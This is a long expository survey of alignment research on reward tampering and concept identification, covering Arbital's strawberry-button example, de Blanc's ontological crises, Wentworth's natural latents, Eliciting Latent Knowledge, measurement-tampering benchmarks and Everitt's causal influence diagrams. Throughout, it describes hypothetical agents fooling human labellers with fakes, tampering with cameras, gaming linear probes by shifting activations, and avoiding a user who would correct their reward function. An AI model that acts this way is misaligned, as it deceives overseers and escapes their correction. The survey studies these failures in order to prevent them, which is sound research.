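The best-known objection is Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training by reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts to learn what raises the score, and then do that. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about what it should be trying to achieve, and it can interfere with that observation. When Cohen put the case to critics on Twitter, they replied that people approach a new game with prior ideas about what counts as success and then revise them. Cohen considers this the same as learning what produces reward.

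Cohen also thinks his critics confuse the claim that an agent is likely to consider the distal hypothesis with the claim that it will consider nothing else. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Where Turner would say that an agent just wants to win at chess, Cohen says that it is certain that reward comes from winning. He thinks that such certainty requires a very strong bias, and that designers can ask whether their agent has it.

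The video-game example is convincing for agents that have to learn new goals while they work, but less so for agents whose goals are settled by the end of training. Cohen argues that an agent that finds it useful to investigate reward in one setting will at least consider doing so elsewhere. That seems likely, but an agent can consider a strategy without adopting it.

Cohen thinks the comparison with evolution, which Turner also draws, has limits because evolution is slow and can learn only from what actually happens. For example, it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good world model could test a policy against imagined changes like this and correct the policy before they happened.

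There is another gap between the experiment and the conclusion, because the piece of paper refutes only the claim that reward will always match the box. The designers may still have wanted the agent to raise the number on the box. What they wanted doesn't matter to a reward maximiser, but an agent that treats reward as evidence of their wishes could reason that a 1 it wrote itself isn't such evidence. This reasoning requires an assumption about how the designers' wishes normally produce rewards. The designers have to supply that assumption because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, the rewards alone can't rule out that the designers just wanted the reward sent.

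### Staying close to the examples, or asking

Arbital discusses several repairs for the strawberry agent, including *conservatism*, which means choosing plans that resemble the positive training cases as closely as possible. If User1 always bought the strawberries at a supermarket, the agent buys the same brand at the same supermarket. Building a robot to press the button resembles nothing in the training data, so the agent doesn't do it.

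This works best if the agent compares whole sequences of events, because on camera a plastic strawberry looks very much like the training cases. Even then, the positive cases include the 15 fakes that fooled User2, so the agent has to aim for what is typical of the positive cases, not just for a close match to one of them. The larger problem is that a conservative agent makes little use of new abilities. It won't grow its own strawberries, and it may have no plan if the supermarket closes. Strict conservatism therefore fails Arbital's requirement that the agent improve as its range of action widens.

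The agent could instead ask which concept the designers meant. Choosing among three concepts takes less than two bits of information, so a single clear answer would be enough. But the way the agent asks is crucial. If it asks by trying out real examples, it gets the following results:

| Experiment | "Strawberry" predicts | "User2 believes it" predicts | "Button" predicts | Label the agent receives |
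|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Have a robot press the button with the pedestal empty | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hide a real strawberry under a cloth on the pedestal | yes | no | no | no |

The button concept always predicts the label correctly, because the label records whether the button was pressed. No experiment that uses the label to check the answer could refute it. The agent interferes with the channel that was supposed to convey what the designers meant, then treats the result as evidence of what they meant. Adding a third person with an override button would only lengthen the causal chain, since the agent could fool or bypass that person too.

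Arbital therefore suggests that the agent ask in words, or describe a hypothetical case in detail from several points of view. User2 would presumably reject a plastic strawberry if the description included a cross-section. This avoids the problem in the table, because the agent can ask without fooling anyone. However, the agent has to treat her answer as a choice between concepts. If it treats the answer as one more label, it can explain that label by taking the goal to be "whatever User2 approves of when she reads a description".

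The description also has to include the facts that matter to her. Cohen finds a similar weakness in a proposal to have people rate imagined histories of an agent's actions and observations. A history might include a program that secretly starts a second agent while every observation looks normal. A person who sees only the history can't be expected to give it the low rating it deserves, so the agent learns what would look good to such a person. The same problem arises if an agent describes the strawberry as a person would see it and leaves out the plastic it knows about.

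### Barring the user from the explanation

Designers could also restrict the concepts the agent may learn. Arbital suggests an algorithm that looks for a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and rules out any relation that passes through the agent's model of User2 or through the force on the button. Existing machine-learning methods might allow a first attempt at this, according to Arbital. The designers would need to know which parts of the agent's model represent User2 and the button.

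Because the rule makes the agent give up accuracy, any permitted concept that recovers some of it has an advantage. In the calculation above, a concept that explained the 15 fakes would save 95 bits, and it wouldn't have to mention User2. The agent might learn a complicated property of the object itself, such as being red, tapering, dotted with pale seeds and topped with green when viewed from two metres away under the lamp. Each part describes the object, but together the parts describe what User2 accepts as a strawberry. A plastic strawberry has this property, so the agent counts it as real. Arbital calls this a *nearest unblocked* problem, meaning that if designers forbid the best solution, a capable agent finds the closest one they haven't forbidden.

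Limiting the concept's complexity could keep such properties out. Suppose that "strawberry" takes 300 bits to state and the complicated property takes 380. Adding the bits for each one's exceptions brings the totals to 438 and 423, so the agent would choose the complicated property. If the designers set a limit of 300 bits once the agent has learned "strawberry" well enough, the agent has to keep the simpler concept.

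But the length of a concept depends on what the agent can already express. After it has learned more about human vision, it might be able to state the same property in 290 bits, which is within the limit. The designers could measure complexity in the language of an earlier version of the agent, but that would make it harder for the agent to improve its concept of a strawberry, for example by learning that some varieties are white. A limit also doesn't help if the wrong concept was simpler from the start, and "looks like a strawberry from the front" may well be simpler than "is a strawberry".

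Arbital also proposes changing the learning algorithm so that it detects when a variable for the object starts to contain information that belongs in the variable for User2, or so that strong rules collect everything about User2 in one place. The agent's model might also be coarse enough that designers watching it learn would notice a hidden model of User2. All three proposals depend on distinguishing information about a strawberry from information about how people see strawberries, and these overlap because the colour of a ripe strawberry is partly a fact about human eyes.

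*Half-baked idea*, an informal proposal, suggests choosing causes that people can easily interact with in everyday life, again with a limit on the model's complexity. People can move chairs and boxes, but they can't easily control individual molecules or photons. This may help distinguish a strawberry from the light it reflects, but it doesn't distinguish a real strawberry from a plastic one, because people can pick up both. A commenter also objects that the agent might find the specified properties in atoms or individual cells, and that the method leaves too much work to whoever writes the specification.

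Arbital says the problem may still be manageable and describes how to test solutions in a toy model. The simulated User2 should make systematic mistakes, and the agent should be able to press the button directly. New patterns of mistakes and new ways of reaching the button should appear only after training, to imitate an agent that is becoming more capable. An algorithm that kept pursuing the simulated strawberry under those conditions would pass a harder test than Yudkowsky's, because fooling User2 would count as a failure.

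### Which link a representation is about

Cohen says in the interview that he took the words "proximal" and "distal" from the *problem of distal content* in the philosophy of mind. When someone sees a strawberry, the strawberry causes a pattern of light, which causes activity in the retina, which causes a state in the brain. Philosophers want to explain why that state is about the strawberry and not about the light or the retina. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan each developed an influential answer in the 1980s.

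For Dretske, a state indicates strawberries if it occurs only when a strawberry is there, and it represents strawberries if its function is to indicate them. It can acquire that function through learning, when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Dretske explains why the state isn't about some earlier stage of perception by appealing to creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones. Sight, smell and touch share no intermediate stage, so the state indicates only their common cause, the strawberry.

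A designer who followed Dretske would need a training period without errors, because a button that User2 also presses for plastic fruit doesn't indicate strawberries. They would also need several routes from the strawberry to the agent with no step in common. In Arbital's example, every label passes through one button, so the labels indicate a press more reliably than they indicate anything else.

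Fodor holds that when a thought has several causes, it is about the one on which the others depend. A plastic strawberry can make someone think "strawberry", but only because real strawberries do. If real ones stopped having this effect, plastic ones would stop too, but real ones would still have it if plastic ones lost it. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. User2's thoughts have this structure, but the label signal doesn't. A robot's press would produce a label even if strawberries never had, whereas a strawberry produces a label only because presses do. The designer would have to build the right dependence into the agent's concept, so that the agent responds to plastic strawberries only because it responds to real ones. One sign of success would be that the agent stops counting an object as a strawberry when it discovers that the object is plastic, even though the button has been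 pressed.

For Millikan, what a state represents depends on how the organism uses it. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but snapping helped its ancestors survive only when those things were food, so on her account the state that makes the frog snap represents food. In an agent trained with a button, reward plays the role that survival played for the frog's ancestors, and reward followed button presses. A designer could make reward depend on real strawberries by having User2 eat each one before she presses the button. Plastic strawberries would then bring no reward, but a robot that pressed the button would still produce it.

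Millikan also allows that an artefact can get its function from its maker's intentions. By that standard, the agent's concept might be about strawberries regardless of how the training went, and an agent that sent a robot to press the button would be malfunctioning. The designer would still have to find a way to prevent the malfunction.

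## Finding the intended variable among the agent's own concepts

Once designers know that they mean the strawberry, and not the observer's belief or the button, they still have to find what represents the strawberry in the agent's world model. Hibbard left this step to unspecified algorithms that match a description to structures in the learned model. Because the agent builds that model itself, the model may contain no single variable for strawberries. A variable that fits the description now may also disappear when the agent learns better biology or physics.

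### When the agent's physics changes

The *diamond maximiser* is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems unusually easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Suppose the agent's first model of the world is a list of atoms with their positions and bonds, and the designers define utility as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others. The agent then finds that quantum mechanics better predicts the results of its experiments, and it adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not basic objects in this model, so it has no list of atoms to count and the utility function has nothing to apply to.

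De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model uses. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Classical physics ties temperature to the movement of atoms, so the goal becomes unclear once the agent's model no longer includes atoms.

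A goal defined by sense data avoids the crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same however the agent explains them. AIXI can keep maximising its reward however its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate its reward signal. He instead looks for a way to carry the old utility function over to the new model.

His procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. The matrix $T^x$ holds the probability of each state change under action $x$, and the matrix $A$ holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

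The translation is a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state is then worth the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. A second map, $\psi$, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so that each model can imitate the other as well as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

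where $D$ measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. The expression $\psi T_0^x \phi$ describes a detour: translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of action $x$ there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model does directly.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that the agent believes has four cells, until it discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. A program that improved random maps step by step found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second new cell with the second old cell, and the fourth new cell with the third old cell. It split the new middle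 cell almost evenly between the second and third old cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

The match is far from perfect, because five cells cannot behave exactly like four. If the agent moves right from the second new cell, it arrives in the third. Predicting through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.283 and gives the fourth cell 0.715, an error of about 1.8 bits.

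Some of the results depend on choices that nothing in the old goal supports. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old cells, the translated goal would give the fourth new cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.496, but nothing in the old goal implied that the middle of a longer corridor was about half as good. A different measure of distance, or different weights on the four terms, could change these utilities. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

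The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Suppose instead that both models contain one state with a diamond in a vault and another with a glass copy there, and that the two states give the same readings and respond in the same way to everything the agent can do. Swapping the two states in both maps doesn't change the score, so the procedure might translate "diamond" as "glass copy". This is unavoidable because De Blanc wants the maps to depend only on the models' structure, not their labels.

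A new action, such as scratching the stone with a steel point, could distinguish the two states. But the procedure assumes that the agent's actions and readings are the same in both models, and de Blanc leaves open what to do when they change. An agent that keeps gaining new actions will often face that situation.

### Values that depend on a person's own model

De Blanc's programmers write the old model themselves, but for most goals the old model exists only in people's heads. John Wentworth describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

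He represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent. Its world model is a causal graph over variables $X$, and it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(a)]$$

where $do(a)$ means that the agent sets its action by intervention. Most of the variables, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent. The agent also works out the value of a variable only when it needs to. Its utility can therefore depend on the happiness of someone it has never thought about.

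The agent's utility depends on the true values of the variables, not on its estimates of them. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is alive and well wants the friend to be well, and a forged letter would not satisfy that hope. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the variables have a definite meaning only within the agent's model, which may be wrong about what exists. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy does not satisfy the value, and nobody can make the ghosts happy because they don't exist.

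The pointers problem is to work out which variables, if any, in the environment or in another agent's model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, and he derived several familiar failures from it.

In one of them, an AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures include mass graves. Most such pictures come from news broadcasts, so the AI learns to prefer worlds in which killings stay out of the news. It has optimised the utility that the person estimates from the pictures, which is the same mistake as serving a plastic apricot.

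The AI could instead ask the person to rank actions, so there are no pictures to distort. It would then maximise expected utility as computed by the person's own model. This works only if the person can foresee what the actions would do, has an accurate model, and has some way to represent the actions. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, might have no way to represent genetic engineering in their world model.

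Learning from a person's behaviour fails for a different reason. Suppose a woman's utility is $h_1 + k\,h_2$, where $h_1$ is her neighbour's happiness, $h_2$ is the happiness of a stranger overseas, and nothing she does affects the stranger. The term $k\,h_2$ adds the same amount to the value of every action, so she behaves identically whether $k$ is 0 or 10. An AI that can do much more than she can might be able to affect the stranger, and it would then need to know $k$, which it could not learn from her choices.

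Giving the AI a better world model does not solve the problem, because the utility function's inputs are variables in the person's model. If the AI uses that model, it inherits the person's errors about the world. If it uses its own, the variables the person cares about may not be defined there.

Wentworth thinks that some human concepts, unlike "ghost", match patterns in the world. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model of the world could discover the same pattern because it helps with prediction. This suggests that some variables ought to appear in any good model.

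### Variables that two models must share

*Natural Latents*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, states conditions that guarantee this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables.

Suppose a jeweller cuts a stone in two and sends the halves to separate laboratories. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two reports, and Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is the material of the stone. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

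- **Mediation:** the two reports are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Everything the reports have in common comes from the material.
- **Redundancy:** either report alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The standard example from physics is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region is enough to determine the temperature of the gas, and given that temperature, the detailed state of one region provides almost no information about a distant one.

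The main theorem is that if Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's determines Alice's. In the exact case, this follows because Alice's variable can be computed from either report alone. The reports are independent given Bob's variable, so the two computed values are too. But the values are always equal, so they can be independent only if Bob's variable already fixes them. Bob's model therefore contains enough information to work out whether the stone is a diamond, even if he has never thought about "diamond".

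A second theorem shows that Alice needs redundancy if she wants this guarantee for every model Bob might have. Bob may explain the connection between the reports by using either report as his latent variable. Alice can recover a variable in both cases only if each report determines it on its own.

The theorems also hold approximately. If each report leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the material and Bob's variable mediates exactly, his variable leaves at most $2\epsilon$. Suppose half of all stones are diamonds, so the material starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If each report is right 99% of the time, one report leaves 0.08 bits and Bob's variable leaves at most 0.16. If each report is right 90% of the time, one report leaves 0.47 bits and the bound rises to 0.94, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only when each report on its own nearly determines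 the material.

This helps somewhat when the agent's theory of physics changes. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new theory explains everything that connects them, then a natural latent from the old theory must be computable in the new one. Temperature is such a variable, so de Blanc's agent might keep its goal even though the new theory has no atoms. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agent would still have to find the right function of its new variables.

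Both results assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables, although they may disagree about other things. They also assume that Alice and Bob divide the evidence into the same two parts, and that each has latent variables that fully explain how those parts are related. Natural latents do not always exist. In the exact case, two observables have one only if each determines the value of the same quantity and the two are independent given that quantity.

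No theorem shows that trained networks form their concepts this way, though *Natural Latents* gives reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system that can pass on only limited information would tend to represent it. The paper also cites signs that concepts converge in practice. Children learn words from a few examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings, and researchers can often merge separately trained networks.

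The theorems apply only to a particular distribution of observations, which is their most serious limit when an agent may fake its evidence. If nobody has ever produced a convincing fake, "is an apricot" and "looks like an apricot" always have the same value, so mathematically they are the same variable. A translation that is perfect on that distribution can fail when an agent becomes able to make wax fruit.

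The choice of observables also affects which variable the theorem identifies. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two clips from the same camera and the data include wax apricots, both clips show how the plate looks but not whether the fruit is real. If $X_2$ is instead a measurement of the fruit's sugar content, the information the two observables share is closer to what the designers mean. Dretske's creatures with several senses pick out the strawberry for a similar reason.

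### Condensation

A single latent variable gives only a limited description of a world in which some facts concern two objects and others concern a thousand. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes natural latents as "a first answer" to the question of whether another mind's concepts must translate into ours, and points to Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* as another approach.

Abram Demski explains the theory in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk with a set of reference notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Ordinary compression would instead minimise the size of the whole library, even if the clerk then had to unpack an unreadable mass of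 text to answer anything.

For example, suppose each of the two laboratory reports contains one bit that identifies the material and one bit about a flaw in the half of the stone it describes. A visitor may ask for either report or both.

| Arrangement | Bits fetched for report 1 | Bits fetched for report 2 | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for each report | 2 | 2 | 4 |
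| The material in a shared notebook, each flaw in its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is the best for every request because it gives "what the stone is made of" its own notebook.

In the probabilistic version, latent variables replace notebooks and entropy replaces length. Higher-level notebooks can help encode the ones below them, just as a book on fluid mechanics can rely on a book on differential equations. The *conditioned score* for a set of questions is therefore the sum of the entropies of the relevant latent variables, each conditioned on those above it. This score is always at least the joint entropy of the answers, and the condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

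*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes Eisenstat's theorem that two agents' concepts match if both agents have perfect condensations of the same answers. In a perfect condensation, any single answer determines every latent variable that contributes to both it and other answers, and the latent variables depend on each other only through those above them. The concepts match in the sense that a latent variable together with everything above it in one agent's model is a function of the corresponding collection in the other's, and vice versa. A further theorem covers imperfect condensations, where the collections compared have to be slightly larger because a concept's neighbours may contain some of the information about it.

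The summary illustrates the method with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all earlier ones scores badly on most sets of points, and so does a model that generates them all from one block of hidden numbers. A model with separate variables for the groups, the clusters and their common shape comes close to the minimum, because a single point indicates fairly well where its cluster lies.

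Natural latents are a special case of condensation in which one variable holds everything the observations share. Condensation also allows variables that apply to only some of the observations, so it may better suit a world model that contains fruit, plates and observers.

Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists several limits. A perfect condensation may be impossible, even approximately. The theory ignores how much computation is needed. Its results also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every tagged notebook, assumptions he finds artificial. If clerks could choose what to fetch and the amount of storage didn't matter, the best library would hold a separate compressed answer to every question, with no shared concepts. Someone also has to choose the questions, which Demski notes already reflect a way of dividing up the world. An agent whose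 questions all concern the camera image might have no use for a notebook on fruit.

### The diamond in the vault

A neural network has no labelled variables, so even if it has a natural latent for "diamond", designers need some way to read its value. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI that operates a vault. The vault contains a diamond, a camera, and so many other sensors and machines that people cannot follow everything the AI does with them.

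A network called the *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan replaces the diamond with a copy or tampers with the camera. To predict the video correctly when there is tampering of either kind, the predictor presumably has to represent it somewhere. Christiano and colleagues want to train the predictor to answer questions about what it represents, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

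One approach adds a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation. People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand, so the training data come from a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. The hope is that if the reporter learns to answer these easy questions correctly, it will also answer the hard ones honestly.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people might have one variable for the diamond, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". A *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions about each point into a value for the people's variable. A *human simulator*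 uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber carries it away in full view | no | no | yes |
| A clumsy fake replaces it in full view | no | no | yes |
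| A perfect copy replaces it out of sight | no | yes | no |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same loss and the data give no basis for selecting one over the other. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator fits the labels better, as with User2's button. An AI that chooses plans by the simulator's approval still has the original incentive to make the camera show something false.

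Christiano and colleagues think that continually adding cameras to guard against one's own AI is unstable. They also examine ways to favour the translator when both reporters fit the data, but conclude that the ones they tried aren't enough. For example, a penalty on complexity favours the translator if the predictor's variables resemble ours. But as the predictor becomes more capable and its variables become stranger, the translation gets longer, while the simulation of a person stays about the same size.

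They deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they worked, therefore called the problem unsolved in the worst case. It added that the bad cases might or might not arise in practice.

### A limit on training by feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns part of this argument into a theorem. If feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour, no training strategy based on it is certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that reports its own beliefs whether or not they are true. This holds even if all the feedback during training is correct.

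Its example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can judge answers about it only from the same reports. Suppose they judge by temperature, which gives the right answer throughout training. Later the thermometer sticks at 30 °C. An honest agent may infer from heavy rain that the sky is overcast, while a simulator says it is sunny because the developers would mark that as correct. The simulator earns the highest reward in both situations. A training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents that earn the highest reward may produce the simulator.

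A strategy could still succeed despite the theorem, which shows that the simulator is possible but not that it is likely. The theorem also does not apply to strategies that examine how the agent arrives at its answers, or to those that prefer some robustly capable agents to others for reasons besides reward. The paper shows that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain conditions.

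### Recovering the model from what the agent does

An agent's behaviour can still reveal a lot about what it believes. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that perform well after many kinds of local change to their environment. If an experimenter knows such an agent's utility function, they can use its behaviour to reconstruct its causal model of everything relevant to that utility. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always acts optimally, and for nearly optimal agents the error grows in proportion to how far they fall short of optimal performance.

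The experimenter looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent must choose between two treatments. The first works only if a hidden variable equals 1, and the second cures half of all patients regardless. The experimenter sets the hidden variable to 1 with a probability that rises gradually from 0, and tells the agent the current probability. If the agent switches to the first treatment at 0.625, it must believe that this treatment cures 80% of the patients for whom it can work, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this with other changes reveals the rest of the agent's model.

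Applying this to the apricot agent would be difficult. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its utility, but fetching apricots does alter them. It also assumes a known utility function, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores the model internally. Levine adds that the recovered model's latent variables may differ from ours.

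### Reading the variable from activations

Researchers can also look inside the network. Its *activations* are the numbers its layers produce for a given input, and a *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to estimate some quantity from those numbers. A linear probe can work well if the activations encode the probabilities of latent variables roughly linearly, and there are theoretical arguments that networks trained to predict text do this under certain conditions.

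But a probe that learns from human labels faces the same ambiguity as the reporter. The network may represent both where the diamond is and where an observer would think it is, and on the easy cases both variables match the labels. Researchers with access to the activations can find the right variable, but they need further evidence to tell which one they have found.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Redwood Research, 2023) provides datasets for testing methods for this kind of problem on language models. Each case has several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. When all of them are positive, the detector has to determine whether the outcome occurred or something tampered with the measurements. This is the same problem as the last row of the vault table, but researchers can score the detector's answers because the dataset's builders know what happened,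 even though the detector's training labels don't include it.

Redwood saw a need for better detection techniques and better benchmarks. It recommended that researchers developing unsupervised methods for reading a model's internals, or ways to control how models generalise, test them on tampering cases. It also suggested training a policy and measuring its success more directly. A fixed dataset tests a detector only on examples that nobody has optimised against it, but an agent that chooses its plans by the detector's output will tend to find the detector's mistakes.

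A probe can classify 99% of plans correctly and still approve mostly bad ones. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 50 keep the diamond safe, and the probe approves all 50 along with 1% of the others. It then approves about 150 plans, only a third of which keep the diamond safe. If the AI gains new ways to deceive the camera, a larger share of the plans it considers may be bad, and the probe may also make more mistakes on plans unlike those in its training data.

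Using the probe's output as a training reward adds another risk, because training can change the activations that the probe reads. If $h$ is the vector of activations and the probe's score is $w \cdot h$, adding a small multiple $c\,w$ to the activations gives

$$w \cdot (h + c\,w) = w \cdot h + c\,|w|^2$$

The score rises regardless of what has happened to the diamond. If the rest of the network makes little use of the direction $w$, this change hardly affects its predictions of the video, so training it to predict well won't prevent the change. Designers can prevent it by freezing the predictor and training only the part that chooses plans. The planner then can't change how the predictor represents the diamond, but it can still search for plans for which the probe's output is wrong.

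## Removing the incentive to tamper with the goal

Designers who have found the right variable still have to build it into the agent's goal, for example by writing a reward function that refers to it. That function is stored on a computer, and the designers may keep updating it. An agent that can access the computer or influence the updates could replace its goal with an easier one. Security measures on the computer help only until the agent can bypass them, so researchers have looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by changing its goal.

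### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs with *causal influence diagrams*, which add an agent to an ordinary causal graph. A square *decision node* stands for an action, a diamond-shaped *utility node* for a quantity the agent maximises, and a round *chance node* for anything else. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node shows a possible causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

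In these diagrams, the directed paths that allow an instrumental goal are those from a decision node to a utility node. If the apricot agent's reward function can change, there are two of them:

action → apricot on plate → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use only the path through the apricot. The other path shows that the agent may gain by changing its reward function, but it doesn't prove that the agent will, because a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists. For example, the agent gains nothing from changing the function if it already gives the maximum reward in every state.

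A lock on the computer would remove the arrow from the action to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues keep that arrow and instead remove the one from later versions of the reward function to the quantity the agent maximises.

### Planning with the current reward function

Their gridworld in which the agent can flip the reward parameters for rocks and diamonds shows what this does. The agent's reward at time $t$ is

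$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The parameters start out with the wrong values, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user sets both parameters correctly. The direct way out of the agent's starting corner crosses that tile, but the agent can walk around it.

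A standard reward maximiser sets both parameters to +1 because it counts on whatever reward function will be in force at each later step.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different rule in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the two agents maximise different sums:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current reward function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

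$S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the pair of parameters at that time. An agent acting at time $k$ can't influence $\Theta_k$, because its value is already settled. Flipping the diamond parameter doesn't help the agent, because the current function still counts a diamond as −1, even if a later function would count it as +1.

However, the agent's later choices will follow the later reward function, so its behaviour can be *time-inconsistent*. For example, it may carry rocks to the goal area and, after a correction, carry them out again to make room for diamonds. The agent can deal with this in two ways when it plans.

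The agent can foresee the change to its reward function. It expects to bring a rock later if it walks around the user, and a diamond if it crosses the user's tile. The current function scores the rock as +1 per step and the diamond as −1, so the agent avoids the user. The diagram for this agent contains a path from its action to the later reward function, then to its later action, and then to the reward.

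Alternatively, the agent can ignore the change and plan as though its present reward function will guide all its later choices. Its diagram then has no path through the later reward function. It expects to bring a rock whether or not it meets the user, so a detour would only waste time. When it crosses the tile, the user corrects the parameters and the agent starts gathering diamonds.

| Agent | What it does about the parameters | What it gathers |
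|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees changes | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores changes | Lets the user correct them | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes gets the right result partly because the user is in its way. If the direct route didn't cross the user's tile, the agent would gather rocks, because it has no reason to seek correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, while the agent that foresees changes would protect it. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on which matters more, protection from accidents or the user's ability to make changes.

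An agent that ignores future changes to its goal also fails to prepare for them. For example, it might smash a diamond to clear the way for a rock just before the user corrects its goal. Everitt and colleagues discuss counterfactual reward functions and direct learning of the intended reward as ways for an agent to plan for corrections without resisting them.

Some existing algorithms may already plan in one of these ways. According to analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite, Q-learning may ignore changes to the reward function. It values an action as if the agent will always choose the best-rated action afterwards. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take the changes into account.

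### What the diagrams assume

These results depend on the assumption that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues build this in by leaving certain arrows out of their diagrams. The assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function. For example, if a shopkeeper admits only agents whose reward function penalises theft, the apricot agent has a reason to change its reward function to get in. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others it will cooperate.

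They also assume that the reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will change. If a user's reaction to tampering reveals something useful, such as where the apricots are, an agent may tamper just to see the reaction. Only the agent that foresees changes needs this assumption. The agent that ignores changes doesn't expect to learn anything from a later reward function, because it plans as though it will never observe one.

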